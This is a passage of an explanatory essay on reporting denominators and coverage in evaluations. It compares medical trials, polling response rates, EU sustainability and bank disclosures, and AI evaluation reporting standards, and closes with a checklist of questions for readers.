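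The note should be in the same document as the headline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, gives a developer no credit for details that appear only in another document.

### Worked models from medicine and polling

Medical researchers have published this kind of accounting for decades. Under CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials that dates from 1996, a trial report includes a flow diagram. The diagram starts with the number of people considered for the trial, shows how many left at each stage and why, and ends with the number in the final analysis.

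The reasons patients leave a trial matter because they are often connected with the treatment. Suppose 100 people start taking a drug, 20 stop because of side effects, and 60 of the other 80 recover. The recovery rate is 75% among those who finished and at least 60% among those who started. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the second figure because nobody knows in advance who will finish.

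An AI evaluator can use the same layout for test tasks:

| Stage | Tasks remaining | Tasks lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 500 | |
| After checking for faults | 480 | 20 had faulty scoring |
| After running the system | 450 | 30 crashed and the evaluator could not repeat them |
| Solved | 270 | |

The system solved 60% of the 450 tasks that produced a result. Its score on all 480 sound tasks would be between 56% and 63%, depending on how many of the 30 crashed tasks it would have solved. A reader who thinks the evaluator was too quick to call tasks faulty can add the 20 excluded tasks back and recalculate.

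Pollsters often don't know whether someone who never answered belonged to the universe. An unanswered telephone number may belong to a household or to an empty office. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) addresses this in its *Standard Definitions*, which sorts every case into categories such as interview, refusal, no contact and unknown eligibility, and defines several response rates that treat the unknown cases differently.

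Suppose an evaluator sends a questionnaire to 40 companies that may develop AI models. Twelve answer. Of the 28 that don't, 16 are known developers, and the evaluator can't tell whether the other 12 develop models or only resell them.

| Treatment of the 12 unclear companies | AAPOR's name | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as developers | Response Rate 1 | 12/40 (30%) |
| Count an estimated half as developers | Response Rate 3 | 12/34 (35%) |
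| Count none as developers | Response Rate 5 | 12/28 (43%) |

AAPOR expects pollsters to state which response rate they used and how they estimated the eligible share. The 43% is justified only if the evaluator has good reason to think that none of the 12 develops models. An evaluator that reports only "response rate: 43%" makes that assumption without disclosing it.

### What EU financial rules require

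The European Supervisory Authorities advise investment firms to report the share of their investments covered by company data separately from the share covered by estimates. If a firm has company data for 55% of its investments, estimates for 25% and nothing for 20%, "80% coverage" would hide how much was estimated. The advice is only a best practice, but in their 2025 report the authorities suggested that the European Commission could write it into the rules.

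In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the firm-level statements on adverse impacts. If that happens, the advice on estimates will matter mainly for funds' own figures. The Commission also proposed three categories of sustainability-related funds. To use one, a fund would have to invest at least 70% of its portfolio in line with its stated strategy. Whether it reaches 70% may depend on the denominator. If €65 million of a €100 million fund qualifies and €10 million is cash, the share is 65% of the whole fund but 72% if cash is excluded.

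The EU regulation on ESG ratings requires providers to publish an overview of their data sources and of how they estimate missing inputs. Subscribers and rated companies get more detail. But the minimum public disclosures don't include the share of inputs that a provider estimated or the share of a market that it rated. A provider that fills gaps with sector averages can therefore publish the same statement whether it estimates 2% of its inputs or 60%.

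Banks face the most detailed requirements. The summary table in the European Commission's template for the green asset ratio shows the assets in the ratio as a share of total assets. Another column gives "non-assessed exposures", covered assets that the bank has not checked against the green criteria. A second table lists the assets in the ratio, the assets outside it by type, and the total, so readers can add them up.

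The invented bank from earlier would report coverage of 60%, because the new method includes €60 billion of its €100 billion in the denominator. Suppose it has not assessed €3 billion of that, or 5% of covered assets. Its ratio of 11.7% is a minimum for the covered assets, and the maximum is 10/60, or 16.7%. The bank has assessed only 57% of its total assets, but readers have to calculate that figure themselves because it is not in the template.

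The template also records some of the reasons for the gap. One column contains lending that the bank itself considered too small to assess, and another contains lending for activities that its borrowers considered too small. Readers can therefore see how much of the gap the bank chose, which most coverage statements don't show.

### What AI reporting standards require

No comparable law sets out a coverage table for AI evaluations, but researchers and government bodies have proposed several voluntary standards. Of these, *STREAM (ChemBio)* has the clearest rule on denominators. For partial credit, a report must give the number of test items the developer used to assess the model. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the length of the original test and how the developer chose the items. A report should also explain how the developer handled questions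 with ambiguous answers, for example by excluding them.

McCaslin and colleagues include a model answer in which human graders could not agree on 7% of responses and excluded them. If a test has 200 responses and graders exclude 14, a model with 93 correct answers among the other 186 scores 50%, but its score over all 200 would be between 46.5% and 53.5%, depending on how many of the 14 were correct. Difficult borderline answers are probably overrepresented among the 14, so readers shouldn't assume that half of them were correct.

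However, each assessment under this standard covers one published test. A developer could run ten tests, publish the six with reassuring results and meet every criterion on those six. McCaslin and colleagues discuss selective disclosure as a known problem, but their item count would not reveal it. To reveal it, the developer would also have to write "we ran 10 tests and report 6" and explain why it left out the other four.

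*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for evaluation reports. It includes questions about which parts of a system the evaluator excluded and whether the evaluator had enough resources to run all the planned tests. An honest answer to the second question could reveal unfinished tests. But the checklist has no question about the number of items, so a report could describe its scope well and still give a percentage with no denominator.

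They also scored how thoroughly 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 described the context of the tests. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources. Only 7 of the 20 specified any available resources, such as time or computing power. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a test is missing because the evaluator ran out of time.

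Reuel and colleagues made no fields compulsory in Evaluation Cards because forms that evaluators must fill in by hand have seldom been widely adopted. Their platform collects published information automatically and shows which fields are empty. It leaves test plans to other records, such as preregistrations, which researchers publish before testing. The platform can therefore show that a published result lacks documentation, but it can't count tests that a developer never published.

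Guidance from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators describe their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty, limitations and conflicts of interest. It doesn't explicitly recommend stating how many items or systems they excluded. In its numerical example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That interval describes how the model might do on similar questions. If the evaluator had started with 120 questions and dropped 20 after seeing the answers, the calculation would give the same interval.

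| Standard | Scope and exclusions | Is a denominator required? |
|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Items used, length of original test, choice of items | Yes, for each published test |
| Staufer and colleagues | Excluded parts of the system, limits on resources | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | Empty fields in published records | No, since no field is compulsory |
| ISED | Limitations, and details to withhold | Not explicitly |

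The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted guidance on automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), and invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft contains voluntary practices in three stages, the last of which is analysing and reporting results. Because the practices are voluntary, evaluators would not have to state the denominator even if the guidance clearly recommended it.

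The best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, or tests of AI agents. It refers readers to other guidance on agents. Agent tests need more careful accounting than most because their runs can drop out of the results in many ways.

### How coverage statements fail

The simplest failure is to omit coverage entirely, as some firms in the European Supervisory Authorities' sample did in their statements on adverse impacts. Others wrote only "N/A" or "No information" for certain indicators, without explaining why. Better statements named the assets the firm had left out of a calculation and explained why.

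National supervisors found that some insurers and pension funds rescale their figures to 100% without saying so, so readers can't tell how much is missing. One firm in the authorities' sample did say that it had adjusted its weights for incomplete data.

A coverage figure can also be wrong. *Thrown under the Omnibus* reports that banks consistently misreported the coverage ratio that accompanies the green asset ratio. This was a much bigger problem than errors in the green ratio itself, which only two of the banks it analysed got wrong in their first disclosures. The article doesn't explain the coverage errors, but a bank could easily divide by the wrong total. If €45 billion of the invented bank's covered assets were eligible for the green criteria, dividing by covered assets would give 75% instead of the correct 60%. Readers can catch such an error only if the bank publishes the amounts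 as well as the percentage.

Impossible values are easier to spot. In the European Supervisory Authorities' data on insurers and pension firms, the highest share of investments in companies that harm biodiversity-sensitive areas is 110%. A share can't exceed 100%, so somebody made a mistake in the calculation or the data entry.

The failure that is hardest to notice is a universe that shrinks until coverage looks complete. An evaluator could describe its work on the 20 developers in four ways:

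| Universe | Number | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 20 | 40% |
| Developers that the evaluator approached | 15 | 53% |
| Developers that replied | 12 | 67% |
| Developers that agreed to take part | 8 | 100% |

Only the first row fits a headline about AI developers, although every row is arithmetically correct and shows a 75% pass rate. In the last two, the universe depends on how companies responded, so a refusal removes the company from the count and raises the reported coverage.

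Published tables can have a similar effect without any intention to mislead. The European Supervisory Authorities report average coverage of 80% for Article 8 funds' exposure to fossil fuels through real estate, but that average is for 65 funds. Another 2,681 had zero coverage, and including them would lower the average to about 2%. Most of those 2,681 funds probably own no property, in which case the authorities were right to leave them out.

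The 13% average coverage for water pollution is reported for 4,924 funds, and another 1,615 had zero coverage. Few of those 1,615 can claim that water pollution is irrelevant to every company they own. If the authorities left them out of the average, as they did for real estate, including them lowers it to about 10%. Readers can correct the average because the authorities published the number of funds with zero coverage next to it.

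If figures on the part of the universe that a metric leaves out are optional, organizations may never publish them. According to *Thrown under the Omnibus*, EU rule-makers designed a second bank ratio to include lending that the green asset ratio missed. They then made it voluntary, and most banks ignored it when it took effect at the end of 2024.

### Cost, confidentiality and security

Evaluators have reasonable objections to publishing all this, and the first is the work involved. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time evaluators are already short of, and that small organisations may find it hardest. One evaluation developer they interviewed said time pressure was one reason current reports leave so much out.

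Much of the information takes little work to report, however. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for *STREAM (ChemBio)* and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Reed and colleagues note that developers could copy some missing details, such as the number of questions, from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Neither group measured how long a full report takes, so their evidence doesn't establish how much of a burden it would be for small evaluators.

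The time needed to prepare a coverage statement depends on when the evaluator starts counting. Recording each refusal or crash as it happens takes seconds, but reconstructing them from old emails and logs may take days. Listing every entity in the universe can be expensive whenever it happens, and an evaluator that can't afford it should limit its headline to the entities it examined. It shouldn't keep a headline about the whole industry and omit the number of missing results to save money.

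Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for third parties. Developers give outside evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may not be invited back. Even totals can reveal a company's result. If a report names seven developers, shows that six of them passed, and gives a total of "6 of 8", readers can tell that the unnamed eighth developer failed.

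Removing the eighth developer would protect it, but the pass rate would rise from 75% to 86% because a company that failed had withdrawn. It is better to agree before testing that the total will include every participant, whatever its result. If a developer insists on a right to withdraw, the evaluator can count that developer among those without a result and state how many participants withdrew. Coverage then falls to 7 of 20, and the range for all 20 becomes 30% to 95%. The evaluator's full data would support a narrower range, but this one is accurate and doesn't reveal whether the developer passed.

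Security concerns apply to some details much more than to others. ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions, methods for getting around safeguards, and test material that developers could use for training. It suggests giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public, and giving developers the full findings. Evaluators can follow this advice and still publish counts. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 disclosed that a private test on biological weapons had 33 questions, as Reed and colleagues describe. An attacker learns almost nothing from that number, but readers can work out that each question is worth about 3 percentage points.

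The reasons for missing results can be sensitive. For example, "We stopped 12 runs because the model had found a working attack" might encourage someone to look for the attack. The evaluator can instead write "12 runs withheld for security reasons" and keep those runs in the denominator. For sensitive details, *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts confirmation by an independent body, such as a government AI institute, so that readers don't have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

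### Checks for a reader

Someone who comes across a percentage in a rating or evaluation can ask:

- Which group does the headline describe, and how many members does it have?
- Do the passes, failures and missing results add up to that number?
- Who decided which entities to cover, and could any of them refuse or withdraw?
- If the report claims 100% coverage, does its universe include those that refused?
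- Do the result and the coverage use the same weights?
- How much of the coverage consists of estimates?
- Would the headline still be true if every missing result went against it?
- Did the publisher run any tests that it doesn't report?
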